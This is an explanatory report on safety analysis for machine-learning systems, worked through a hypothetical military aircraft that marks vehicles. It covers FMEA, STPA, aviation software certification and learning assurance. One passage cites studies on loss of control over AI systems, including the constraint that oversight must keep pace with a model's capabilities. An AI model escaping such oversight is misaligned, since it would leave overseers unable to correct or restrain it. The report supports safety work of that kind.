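
Suppose the network wrongly marks 80% of loaded pick-ups and 1.2% of other civilian vehicles. If loaded pick-ups make up 1% of the civilian vehicles in the test images, the overall error rate for civilian vehicles is about 2%, which looks acceptable. In a market town where loaded pick-ups make up 20% of civilian vehicles, the rate is about 17%.

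This reply seems right, but it only partly answers Khlaaf. A neural network's failure rate depends on both the network and where it is used, whereas a valve's failure rate in one plant can often be applied to a similar plant. Estimating the network's rate would require knowing the mix of vehicles in the town and the error rate for each type under local conditions. Fenn and colleagues, who work in the aviation industry and research, likewise report that there is no broadly accepted technique for determining the failure rates of machine learning components. They mention a 2020 claim to have done so for a safety-critical aviation application, but say that key parts of the method were withheld from public scrutiny.

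Khlaaf's own proposal also needs a probability for each hazard, but Khlaaf calls estimating failure probabilities for AI an open problem and leaves likelihoods outside the paper's scope. The objection therefore applies to any method that needs a likelihood, including the Pentagon's matrix. Khlaaf still sees a place for FMEA in assessing hardware components, within a wider assessment of the system, so the camera row would remain.

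### What practitioners make of it

Others have tried to adapt FMEA to machine learning, mostly in civilian settings. For *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 practitioners who worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning at six companies in the summer of 2022. The researchers wanted to know how practitioners managed those risks, what hindered them, and what FMEA and STPA (the method for finding commands that are unsafe in context) could add. Participants heard a five-minute introduction to FMEA, with a car tyre as the example, and then discussed it for about ten minutes.

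Participants strongly agreed that such methods would bring useful structure to their work. They also saw value in the first step, listing the system's functions or development stages, but some said the model itself would be hard to divide into functions. One research scientist said that in larger models "the boundaries are not there anymore". An analyst can write "recognises rocket launchers" on the worksheet, but cannot point to a separate part of the network that does it. Participants were also unsure that they could list every failure mode, and they noticed that FMEA has no systematic way of considering how people interact with the system. None of them had a background in safety engineering, so these are first impressions.

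*Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering* (Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic, 2022) describes teams' existing practices. The Carnegie Mellon researchers, who had Defense Department funding, approached 37 people and interviewed eight. Only one interviewee mentioned a formal, tracked process within their company. Teams kept records in spreadsheets, struggled to keep up with the pace of development and, like some of Rismani's participants, found it hard to break AI systems into components.

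Some organisations had also been discouraged from looking for hazards because finding them might make the organisation culpable. The sample is too small to show how common this is, but it is a serious weakness for a method that depends on people writing down what could go wrong, since a row may be missing because nobody wanted to write it. Three years later, *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) still described FMEA and STPA as rarely adopted for products with machine learning, and attributed this to the effort involved and developers' lack of safety expertise.

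### What FMEA finds and misses

Because a model is difficult to divide into parts, analysts can instead examine the steps that produced it. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues did this for text-to-image software in *Beyond the ML Model* (2023). They analysed six steps for filtering the training data and found 22 failure modes, 12 with clear social or ethical implications. For example, a filter meant to remove text in other languages might also remove new English words used by particular social groups. The lead author spent 10 to 12 hours on each analysis and did not need detailed information about the model.

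The same exercise would suit the vehicle network. A filter that discards blurred training images might also discard most of the images taken in dust, and an analyst could notice this without understanding the network's parameters. The researchers call their analysis a proof of concept, and it offers no evidence of how often the failures occur. Others have taken up the idea. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) lists a 2025 SAE paper that applies FMEA to the development process for machine learning in safety-critical products.

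Nair and colleagues (2026) tested whether an earlier expert FMEA of the Radiation Planning Assistant had missed any failure modes. The system, from the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas, outlines organs and tumours and plans the treatment. The experts had listed 290 possible failure modes. Team members asked four large language models for more and received 190 suggestions. After they removed duplicates and suggestions that were irrelevant or meaningless, 79 new ones remained.

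Only three of the 79 scored above 125, the team's threshold for high risk, and all three were about people. The worst, at 360, was that users might skip the quality check because they assumed the software had already done it. The other two were that everyone might leave the checking to someone else, and that nobody might be assigned to check the outlines. The aircraft could have the same weakness if the operator assumes an intelligence officer has checked the marks, while the officer assumes the operator will.

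The study shows that a long expert list can be incomplete, but not that the new failures are likely. Two groups of clinical users in South Africa found several of the new failures plausible but had not encountered most of them in practice.

The language models and the experts rated the same 79 failures on the same scales, but the average priority number was 110 from the models and 36 from the experts. The models rated the failures as more severe and harder to detect. There was no record of actual failures to compare the scores with, so it is unclear which were closer to the truth. *A risk assessment of automated treatment planning and recommendations for clinical deployment*, an earlier FMEA of the same system, acknowledges that the method is "by nature subjective" and may not represent the true risk.

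Hospitals have compared FMEA with incident records, though for ordinary procedures and not for AI. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* compared teams' worksheets on the use of two antibiotics with 22 reported incidents. The teams had foreseen the type of failure in 13 of them, and seven of the nine they missed were omitted doses. Their probability scores also bore little relation to how often staff reported each failure. Incident reports are an imperfect measure, since staff do not report everything, but *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* found a similar result at a British radiotherapy centre, where the FMEA had missed 13 of 38 incidents.

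If experienced staff can overlook a missed dose, a team analysing a new network should expect gaps in its worksheet too. It makes sense to keep adding to it, and *Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident‐driven FMEA feedback loops* describes a reporting system linked to the FMEA database for this purpose. Pan and colleagues also favour adapting FMEA for AI, but warn that incident reports do not give a rate unless someone records how much the system was used. Ten civilian vehicles wrongly marked out of 1,000 would be a much higher error rate than ten out of a million.

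### Replacing guesses with measurements

A fault tree can be useful without any probabilities. If analysts draw "no dusty ambulances in the training images" as a single cause beneath both ambulance detectors, the diagram shows that one gap can make both fail. They can then collect the missing images or look for a detector that works differently, without knowing how common dusty ambulances are.

Analysts can also replace some of the scores on an FMEA worksheet with measurements, and detection scores are a good place to start. In *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools*, researchers used an FMEA to choose errors and planted them in radiotherapy cases. Reviewers caught 75% of the errors planted in treatment requests. After the researchers improved the display, five new reviewers caught all of them. In *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin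 errors*, adding information to the plans did not help reviewers notice when a user had entered the wrong safety margin around a tumour, and they often flagged plans that had no error. Both tests were small, but the second is a reason not to assume that a better display will solve the problem.

A programme could test the aircraft's operators in the same way by planting wrong marks in recorded footage. It should count how many of these they approve and how many correct marks they reject. On the medical scale described earlier, a failure that goes unnoticed more than one time in five gets the top detection score. If operators approved wrong marks on loaded pick-ups that often, the detection score would rise from 7 to 10 and the priority number from 210 to 300. The occurrence score of 3 would still be a guess until someone tested the network on pictures from the town.

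## Analysing unsafe commands across the whole system

A system can harm people even when every part works as designed. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a Navy pilot who was ordered to aim at the aircraft in front and fire a dummy missile as a test. Apparently nobody knew that the software would pick another missile if the selected one was badly placed. An antenna stood between the dummy and its target, so the software fired a live missile instead. The pilot followed the plan and the software worked as designed, so a list of component failures would not have included the problem.

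System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson of MIT has been developing since 2004, is meant to catch such cases. It treats safety as a problem of control, in which people and software give commands, receive information about the results and have to keep the system within safe limits. Analysts first look for commands that would be dangerous in a particular situation, then for their causes, which need not include a broken part.

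### The four steps

1. Name the losses and hazards. A loss is anything that the people with a stake in the system find unacceptable, such as a death or a failed mission. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss in the worst surroundings. Engineers at a nuclear plant cannot control the wind, but they can control the release of radioactive material, so the release is the hazard. Analysts then invert each hazard to get a constraint, such as "the plant must not release radioactive material".
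2. Draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what. Commands run down the page and feedback runs up. Each controller, human or machine, has a "process model", meaning its current picture of the situation.
3. Find the unsafe control actions, which are commands that lead to a hazard in a particular context. Analysts invert these into constraints too.
4. Find the loss scenarios. These explain why a controller might give an unsafe command, or why a safe command might not take effect.

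In the third step, analysts check each command for four ways in which it can be unsafe:

- The controller does not give it.
- The controller gives it when it is harmful.
- The controller gives it too early, too late or out of order.
- It stops too soon or continues too long, if it is a command that lasts for some time.

Leveson and Thomas call these four types "provably complete", but that applies only to the types, and analysts still have to think of the situations. They should describe the true situation rather than what the controller believes. For example, "the operator approves an attack on a civilian van" is an unsafe control action, while the operator's belief that the van is military is one of its possible causes.

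### The control structure of the vehicle marker

For the vehicle-marking aircraft, the losses might be civilian casualties, casualties among friendly troops and a failed mission. Three hazards follow:

- H1: The aircraft is attacking a civilian vehicle.
- H2: The aircraft is attacking a military vehicle while civilians whom the commander has not taken into account are within range of the blast.
- H3: A military vehicle is about to fire on friendly troops and the aircraft is not attacking it.

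Leveson and Thomas advise against using ambiguous words like "unintended" to describe a hazard. Analysts therefore have to spell out which attacks they mean, although it would be simpler to borrow the term "unintended engagement" from the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons.

The control structure also needs a commander, who authorises attacks in a certain area for a certain time:

| Controller | Commands | Feedback |
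|---|---|---|
| Commander | Authorises attacks in an area, or withdraws the authorisation | The operator's reports |
| Operator | Points the camera, approves or rejects marked vehicles, aborts an attack | Video with the network's marks on it |
| Neural network | Places, keeps and removes marks | Images from the camera |
| Flight computer | Steers the aircraft and releases the weapon | Position, speed and weapon status |

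The network is hard to fit into this analysis because its marks are arguably feedback to the operator, not commands. Leveson and Thomas say that confusing the two usually matters little, since analysts will examine missing and delayed feedback in the fourth step anyway. Treating a mark as a command to the display is useful here because analysts then have to consider all four ways it could be unsafe.

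The table already shows some gaps. The commander never sees the video and depends on the operator's account of it. The network marks only military vehicles, so nothing on the screen draws attention to people on foot.

### Unsafe commands and their constraints

The following unsafe control actions cover all four controllers. N stands for a number of seconds that the programme would have to set.

| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard | Constraint |
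|---|---|---|---|
| Not given | The operator does not approve an attack on a correctly marked rocket launcher that is about to fire on troops, with no civilians nearby | H3 | The operator must approve such an attack within N seconds |
| Given when harmful | The network marks a civilian pick-up truck as military | H1 | The network must not mark civilian vehicles |
| Given when harmful | The operator approves an attack on a civilian pick-up truck | H1 | The operator must not approve an attack on a civilian vehicle, whatever its mark |
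| Too late | The operator approves an attack on a correctly marked rocket launcher after civilians have arrived beside it | H2 | The operator must not approve an attack once civilians have arrived, unless the commander has taken them into account |
| Too late | The flight computer releases the weapon long after the approval, when the street has filled with people | H2 | The flight computer must not act on an approval older than N seconds |
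| Continues too long | The commander's authorisation stays in force after the front line has moved and civilians are using the road again | H1, H2 | The authorisation must end before civilians return to the road |

The second row stays in the table even though the operator might reject the mark. STPA is a worst-case method, and Leveson and Thomas do not let analysts drop an unsafe command just because a safeguard exists. But under MIL-STD-882E, a programme that claims credit for the operator's approval may have to do less work on the software.

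Some of the constraints also conflict. An operator who must quickly approve an attack on a rocket launcher has less time to check for civilians. The analysis can identify this conflict but does not resolve it, because somebody has to decide how much danger to the troops to accept in order to protect civilians. Leveson and Thomas allow stakeholders to rank losses, so a programme could at least make that decision before an operator has to make it under pressure.

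### A correct mark and a late approval

The fourth row describes an accident in which no component fails. Suppose the network correctly marks a rocket launcher in an empty street. The operator zooms in to check the mark and spends 30 seconds comparing the vehicle with reference pictures. After 20 seconds, a bus stops beside the launcher and passengers get off, outside the zoomed-in view. The operator approves the attack, and the aircraft hits the launcher as intended, with the bus and passengers beside it.

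The network was right, the camera worked, and the operator checked the mark carefully. The fault tree for attacks on civilian vehicles would not include this case because the target was military. An FMEA team might think of it, but no component failure would lead them to it.

In STPA, analysts work backwards from the approval. The operator believed the street was empty, which was true when the check began but no longer true when it ended, and the display showed nothing that could have corrected that belief. This suggests several remedies that do not involve retraining the network, such as keeping a wide view of the street on the screen or requiring another look at the surroundings just before approval. Researchers could also test for the problem by showing operators footage in which civilians arrive during the check and counting how many operators notice.

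When a pick-up truck is wrongly marked, analysts working backwards find more familiar causes, such as gaps in the training images and an operator who has come to trust the marks. Analysts who include security would also ask whether an enemy could have caused the mark or tampered with the video.

Safe commands can also fail to take effect. An operator might notice the bus after approving the attack and order the aircraft to abort, but the data link could drop the order. The control structure shows only that the operator can send an abort order, so analysts cannot assume that the aircraft will receive it or carry it out.

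### The Army's air-launched drones

The safety office at the Army's Aviation and Missile Command has applied STPA to "launched effects", which are drones that another aircraft releases in flight. One reason, according to Mutuel, was that STPA lets specialists in hardware, software, cybersecurity and human factors, who normally do separate analyses, work on the same one and consider how their areas affect each other. The method also covers hazards that do not come from failures, including those due to doctrine, training or culture. The office therefore saw it as a way to assess the combined risk of equipment and operation, and identified it as a technique for evaluating AI systems.

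The office drew up a list of stakeholders in July 2023 for missions involving a new scout helicopter, a programme that the Army cancelled in February 2024. It has seven groups:

- commanders
- aircraft operation personnel, including aircrew, mission planners and the remote operators of drones
- maintenance and logistics staff
- the authorising officer and wider staff
- combatants on the ground, such as scouts and special forces
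- noncombatants
- pilot instructors

The office derived the list from sources including military doctrine and the law of armed conflict. It left out "bad actors", such as enemy forces and hackers. This makes sense because stakeholders are the people whose losses the analysis should prevent, and an enemy can still appear among the causes of those losses. Because the list includes noncombatants, the analysis counts civilian deaths as a loss from the first step. But Mutuel also says that every stakeholder needs representation in the analysis, and gives operation, sustainment, engineering and training as examples. None of these obviously represents civilians, who might know the most about when a street is busy.

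Mutuel reports that the work identified missing interfaces (connections the system needed but the design lacked) and generated test cases spanning several disciplines. That is encouraging, but Mutuel does not list the interfaces or the tests, so readers cannot judge how serious the gaps were or whether an older method would have found them.

The office concludes that methods like STPA "carve an avenue but not a complete solution", because soldiers will use some AI systems in flexible and uncertain ways.

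### Comparisons with FMEA and other methods

Leveson and Thomas make the much stronger claim that, in the many comparisons with traditional methods, STPA found every causal scenario the older methods found, and many more, at much lower cost. They are the method's main proponents, and more independent studies give a less one-sided picture.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, had 21 students derive safety requirements for the software in train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system. The students worked in three groups of seven. Each group used all three methods, one on each system, with two hours for each task.

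| Method | Share of all requirements found | Types of requirement covered | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| Fault tree | 23% | 30% | 88 minutes |

The students found about 36% more requirements with STPA than with FMEA but took 23% longer, so part of the advantage may reflect the extra work. The first column gives each method's share of all the requirements the students reported, so the shares add up to 100%. They do not measure what fraction of the necessary requirements anyone found. The students had little experience of safety analysis, which may explain why STPA was slower here even though Leveson and Thomas say it is cheaper.

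In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) applied both methods to a car system that looks for obstacles, warns the driver and brakes if the driver does not respond. Like the vehicle marker, this system uses software to interpret a camera's pictures and alert a person. The researchers found 21 hazards with FMEA and 22 with STPA, including 13 found with both. The other eight FMEA hazards were missing from the STPA results, which contradicts the claim that STPA finds everything the older methods do.

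STPA gave more detailed causes, especially for communication errors such as delayed signals. Neither analysis identified a hazard involving human error. The researchers suggest that the system has too little human input for such hazards, but it does depend on a driver noticing a warning, so the analysts may also have overlooked something. The study covered only one system and few hazards, so it cannot show which method is better in general.

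Other comparisons favour STPA. *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* rates it above functional hazard analysis, in which engineers consider how each function of a system could go wrong. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner also cite a study of an aircraft's wheel brakes by Leveson and others, in which STPA revealed hazards that the standard civil aviation process had omitted, particularly in software, human factors and operations.

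It seems best to use both methods for the vehicle marker. FMEA is good for examining the camera and the data link, while STPA is more likely to reveal the late approval. In the collision avoidance study, each method also found hazards that the other missed.

### Applications to AI in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has extended STPA to AI, mostly outside the military. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) examines how AI companies could fit the method into their existing safety work on the most capable models. For example, if an unsafe command becomes possible only once a model has a certain ability, analysts can help decide where to set the threshold for extra precautions. Tests of the model can also improve the analysts' account of what each controller knows. The paper says each of these links needs further investigation so that developers can weigh the benefits against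 the costs.

Two other papers deal with loss of control over AI systems. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) stresses that each AI in a system might operate exactly as trained and still contribute to a hazard. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) derives constraints by inverting hazards. One constraint is that safeguards and oversight must always match or exceed the actual capabilities and autonomy of the model in use. If they fall short, the system must detect the mismatch, then strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model.

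A similar constraint would suit the vehicle marker: the system must detect when the aircraft is flying somewhere the programme has not tested its network, and stop showing marks. Checking the aircraft's position against a map of approved areas is easy, but it is much harder to detect that a familiar town looks different because half its buildings are now rubble.

Other researchers have applied the method to different kinds of harm. *E-LENS* (2025) uses it to check AI systems against ethical requirements, and counts unfairness and damage to reputation as losses. Researchers at MIT, including Leveson and Thomas, used it to examine health software at the US Department of Veterans Affairs. That software is a closer parallel to the aircraft because it includes systems that advise clinicians on decisions. According to their report, such software depends on effective oversight, feedback and management.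 An operator looking at marks on a screen depends on them too.

### Likelihood, the team and the trained model

STPA does not produce probabilities, which Rismani and colleagues list as one of its differences from FMEA. Like Khlaaf, Leveson and Thomas object to treating software as though it failed at random, and they extend the objection to people. Leaving probabilities out avoids the false precision of a guessed occurrence score. But the STPA results would not show that the network makes about 20 wrong marks on every pass over the town, while the data link might lose an abort order once a year. Analysts can rank unsafe commands by the severity of the losses, but an official who has to accept a risk under MIL-STD-882E still needs an estimate of likelihood from another source.

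The results also depend heavily on the team, which Mutuel calls "foundational to success". Mutuel recommends a facilitator, a mix of disciplines and people willing to question their own assumptions. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal procedure for the last step, partly because newcomers can get stuck there and reviewers need a way to find gaps. A better procedure should help, but someone still needs local knowledge, such as the fact that builders in this town carry pipes on their roofs.

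Language models might take over some of the work. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) describes a tool that uses them for repetitive parts of the analysis, and suggests that this may reduce engineers' workload and make the results more consistent. Programmes should check the output carefully, because the radiotherapy team had to discard many of the language models' suggestions from its FMEA.

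Writing down a constraint does not ensure that a neural network will satisfy it, and this is the most serious limit of applying this analysis to one. An engineer can enforce the time limit on approvals with a few lines of ordinary code in the flight computer and test that a late approval has no effect. Nobody can do the same for "the network must not mark civilian vehicles". Developers can add loaded pick-up trucks to the training images and test the network again, but this will only lower the error rate on the trucks they test, and the constraint allows no errors.

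## How aviation verifies software, and what changes with a trained model

Civil aviation regulators want any failure that could destroy an airliner to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Nobody can test a program for long enough to demonstrate that rate, so the industry relies on disciplined development. Engineers write down what the software must do, connect every piece of code to a requirement, and test the code against those requirements. They cannot trace a trained neural network to requirements in the same way, and aviation authorities are still working out what should replace that step.

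### How many clean trials a claim needs

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n. If engineers see no failures, the 95% upper bound on p is the value at which such a clean run would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The amount of testing rises quickly as the claim gets stronger:

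| Claimed failure rate | Testing needed without a single failure |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 trials | 300 trials |
| 1 in 1,000 trials | 3,000 trials |
| 1 in 1,000,000 trials | 3 million trials |
| 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion hours |

Three billion hours is about 340,000 years, so a thousand copies running continuously would need 340 years. A single failure raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so supporting a claim of one in 1,000 then takes 4,700 trials. If engineers fix the fault, they have a different program, and the old trials are no longer direct evidence about it.

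In 1993, Butler and Finelli, of NASA, argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that testing cannot establish such low failure rates for software. Running several separately written versions of a program does not help, because engineers would need just as much testing to show that the versions fail independently. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, published the same year, Littlewood and Strigini argued that an observer who starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for t hours without failing should give it only about even odds of running for another t hours without failing. A year of operation without failure therefore supports only about even odds for one more year, which is far short of a billion hours.

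The claims that matter for the vehicle-marking aircraft are weaker, and testing can verify some of them. Suppose the operator misses one wrong mark in 100. To keep wrong approvals at one in a million, the network may wrongly mark no more than one civilian vehicle in 10,000. Verifying that rate would take 30,000 trials without a wrong mark. The network in the example wrongly marks 2% of civilian vehicles, so it would probably fail within the first hundred or so trials.

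The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble actual use. Suppose testers have 3,000 video frames of only 30 loaded pick-up trucks. If the network gives the same answer for every frame of a truck, they have 30 trials, and a perfect score bounds the error rate at about 10% instead of 0.1%. If all 30 trucks come from one country and the network will be used in another, the bound applies only to trucks in the first country.

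### What DO-178C requires

DO-178C, the civil standard for airborne software, starts from the system safety assessment. Engineers ask what the worst effect of a software failure would be, and the answer sets the level of rigour:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Code that the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 71 | Every statement and decision, and every condition within a decision |
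| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 | Every statement and decision |
| C | Major: injuries or a much heavier workload for the crew | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor: slight inconvenience | 26 | No set amount |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | None |

Developers break the system's requirements down into high-level software requirements, then into low-level ones detailed enough to program from, and then into code. They keep records that let a reviewer trace each requirement to the code that carries it out and the tests that check it, and trace each line of code back to the requirements that explain why it exists.

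Developers write tests from the requirements and then measure how much of the code those tests exercised, called structural coverage. Suppose the aircraft's flight computer may release a weapon only if the operator has approved the attack, the approval is recent, and the aircraft is inside the authorised area. For Level A, the developers must show that each condition can change the outcome on its own. Four tests are enough, one in which all three conditions hold and three in which a different condition fails each time. If some code never runs during the tests, a test or a requirement may be missing, or the code may be there without any requirement calling for it.

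The standard also calls for developers to check abnormal conditions. Engineers examine equipment failures, invalid inputs and degraded sensor data to confirm that the system still operates safely, according to Military Aerospace's *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*.

DO-178C levels do not correspond to failure rates, so meeting Level A does not establish that software fails less than once in a billion hours. Confidence in the software comes from disciplined development, which removes the faults that people know how to look for, and from the good record of airliners built this way. It also depends on the requirements being right. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, flight-control software was working as designed when it repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to faulty readings from one sensor.

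### Where a trained model breaks the chain

A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards in America and Europe, has worked on this problem since 2019. It first produced a gap analysis, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, to explain how and why existing standards "cannot be reliably used" for AI. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) contrasts machine learning with conventional software, which people design for other people to understand and whose source code they can trace to the functions it performs. In machine learning, the training process produces the low-level design, and nobody can trace that design directly to the system's purpose.

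A programme can still set high-level requirements for the vehicle marker and link them to tests. For example, it can require the network to mark at least 95% of military vehicles and no more than 2% of civilian ones. But no low-level requirement specifies that one of the network's millions of parameters should be 0.031 rather than 0.029, so a reviewer has nothing to check the value against.

Structural coverage loses most of its value too. The code that runs a neural network consists mainly of loops that multiply numbers, add them up and replace negative results with zero. Processing one ordinary photograph runs nearly every line and takes both branches of the only common decision, which is whether a result is negative. The tests could therefore reach full coverage with a single picture of a tank, even if no one has tested the network on a pick-up truck.

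Some researchers have proposed counting how many of the network's units, called neurons, become active during testing. Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020) found in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* that tests designed to activate more neurons tended to reveal fewer errors and use less natural pictures. A programme that adopted this measure could raise its score without learning much about the network.

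DO-178C still suits all the software around the network. If a programmer swaps the red and blue channels of the camera image before passing it to the network, ordinary reviews and tests should catch the error. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) similarly treats AI built from rules written by people as "just software", for which standard testing methods work, and concentrates on machine learning.

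### A stated domain and the data to cover it

The new proposals start from the operational design domain, the stated conditions of use. For a pump, engineers might state a range of temperatures and pressures. For the vehicle marker, the domain could begin like this:

| Characteristic | Values |
|---|---|
| Season | Winter, spring, summer, autumn |
| Light | Day, dusk, night |
| Air | Clear, haze, dust, rain |
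| Ground | Town, open road, farmland, woodland |
| Height | Low, medium, high |
| Camera angle | Steep, oblique, shallow |

The six rows give 1,728 combinations, and the table does not yet include types of vehicle, roof loads or damaged buildings. Showing an error rate below one in 1,000 in each combination would take about 5 million error-free trials. A programme could instead test a small set of combinations in which every pair of values occurs at least once. That might need fewer than 30 combinations, but it would miss an error that appears only in dust, at dusk and from a shallow angle.

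Developers then turn the domain into data requirements. One might read: "The test set shall contain 3,000 different loaded pick-up trucks, filmed in every listed type of weather, and two people shall label each one independently." A reviewer can check this, as well as who collected the images and what was discarded. The data can therefore provide part of the traceability that the code has lost. EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation regulator, expects controls on how developers collect, select and label data and on how well the data represent the intended use. In the same paper, written for a regional conference of aviation authorities, EASA suggests that the authorities ask applicants what the system should not be used for.

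Connecting the description to the network is harder. EASA distinguishes the operational domain of the whole system from the narrower design domain of its machine learning part. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, 2026) finds that the agency gives only limited guidance on defining these domains and keeping them traceable to each other. For example, a system-level condition such as "urban areas in daylight" has to be translated into image properties, such as how many pixels a vehicle occupies, how deep the shadows are, and how much of the vehicle a wall may hide.

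### Learning assurance and bounds on generalisation

EASA calls its substitute for the lower part of the DO-178C chain learning assurance. The agency developed the idea with Daedalean, a Swiss company working on visual landing guidance, in a 2020 report called *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks*. The work follows this order:

1. Set requirements for the machine learning component and its domain.
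2. Collect and label data, and keep the test images apart from the training images.
3. Choose and train the network, recording every setting so that someone else can repeat the training.
4. Verify the trained network on the test images, including small disturbances such as noise or blur.
5. Convert the network to run on the aircraft's processor and verify it again, because rounding or compression can change its answers.
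6. Go back and check that the data and requirements were adequate.

Step 4 depends on generalisation, meaning how well a network performs on cases it did not train on. Statistics offers a guarantee. For a network tested on n independent images it has never seen, with 95% confidence:

true error rate ≤ test error rate + √( ln(1/0.05) / 2n )

With 10,000 images the added term is 1.2 percentage points, so a network that errs on 2% of the test images has a true error rate of at most 3.2%. This guarantee weakens if developers try 100 networks on the same images and keep the best one, because that network may have scored best partly by luck. They then have to divide the 0.05 in the formula by 100, which raises the added term to 1.9 points. An assessor should therefore ask how often the developers have used the test set.

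A stronger result would predict performance from the training data alone, but classical bounds of this kind are useless for large networks. With 10 million parameters and 100,000 images, the upper limit they place on the error rate exceeds 100%. *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks with Many More Parameters than Training Data* (Dziugaite and Roy, 2017) gives tighter bounds for a simple task with handwritten digits. It guarantees error rates of no more than about 16% to 22% for networks that actually erred about 3% of the time. This advanced the theory, but such a bound could not justify approving a weapon.

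These guarantees apply only if the images in use come from the same source as the test images, so the 1.2-point margin does not cover use in a new town, where accuracy may fall by much more.

### The civil standards are still drafts

The SAE and EUROCAE committee is turning learning assurance into a standard (ARP6983 at SAE, ED-324 at EUROCAE). The two organizations presented the seventh draft to the FAA in August 2025. It introduces a "machine learning constituent", a bounded package containing one or more models and the data processing they need, which assessors treat as a single item. Learning assurance applies inside the package, and ordinary safety analysis applies outside it.

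The draft covers only supervised learning, in which people label the examples, and the network may not keep learning in service. It goes no higher than Level C, so developers may not use it if the hazard assessment calls for Level A or B. A mark that leads an operator to destroy a civilian vehicle would be Hazardous or Catastrophic if the civil categories applied to people on the ground. The vehicle marker would therefore fall outside the first edition, unless a separate safeguard built to a higher level justified a lower level for the network. The first edition also leaves out information security and human factors, which both matter a great deal for this aircraft.

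The presentation also describes safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". If the requirement allows up to 2% of civilian vehicles to be marked as military, a network that wrongly marks 1.9% of them counts as correct. In conventional software, a known wrong answer is a defect that somebody must fix or justify. The draft's approach is probably unavoidable for neural networks, but it makes the choice of threshold much more important.

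Publication of ED-324 has slipped repeatedly. In mid-2025, EUROCAE was aiming for 31 December 2025. The August presentation gave a target of June 2026, after a ballot had produced about 1,800 comments. In late October 2026, the committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still listed the document as a draft, now due on 31 December 2026. Separate reports on human factors and information security have the same target date, and worked examples should follow by mid-2027.

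EASA is writing regulations at the same time. In November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, a proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI that responds to the European Union's AI Act. According to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026), the proposal covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or cooperate with them. The vehicle marker would be classed as an assistant because a person makes the decision. EASA warns, however, that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

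Comments on the proposal closed on 10 March 2026, and EASA had not published its responses by 10 September. A second proposal is meant to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that it would come in 2026, but in September Ryan still described it as a future step. EASA (2026) has also extended its technical guidance, which is also in draft, to systems that operate with no person present and to reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error.

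None of this binds a military programme. European aviation law excludes military flights, and the AI Act excludes systems built solely for defence. A defence ministry could still adopt the methods, but no finished civil standard exists.

### Proving a property of a small network

Formal verification can avoid the need for so many trials by proving mathematically that a program has a stated property for every input in a given range, including untested ones. DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, already lets developers replace some tests with proofs. Khlaaf doubts that formal verification carries over to machine learning, but it has worked for some small networks.

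ACAS Xu tells uncrewed aircraft how to avoid collisions. Its original logic was a table of about two gigabytes, too large for many aircraft computers. Researchers trained 45 small neural networks, each with 300 neurons, to imitate the table. Each network receives five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, the direction to it, its relative heading and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five possible instructions: a weak or strong turn to either side, and "clear of conflict", meaning no turn.

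A much smaller network illustrates the method. Suppose the input x lies between 0 and 1, and two neurons compute:

a = max(0, 2x − 1)

b = max(0, 1 − x)

The output is a + b, and engineers want to prove that it never exceeds 1.5. Each neuron can reach 1 by itself, so a quick estimate gives a maximum of 2, which is too high to prove the property. They can instead split the problem at x = 0.5, where the first neuron switches on. The output is 1 − x below that point and x above it. Neither formula can exceed 1, so the property holds for every input.

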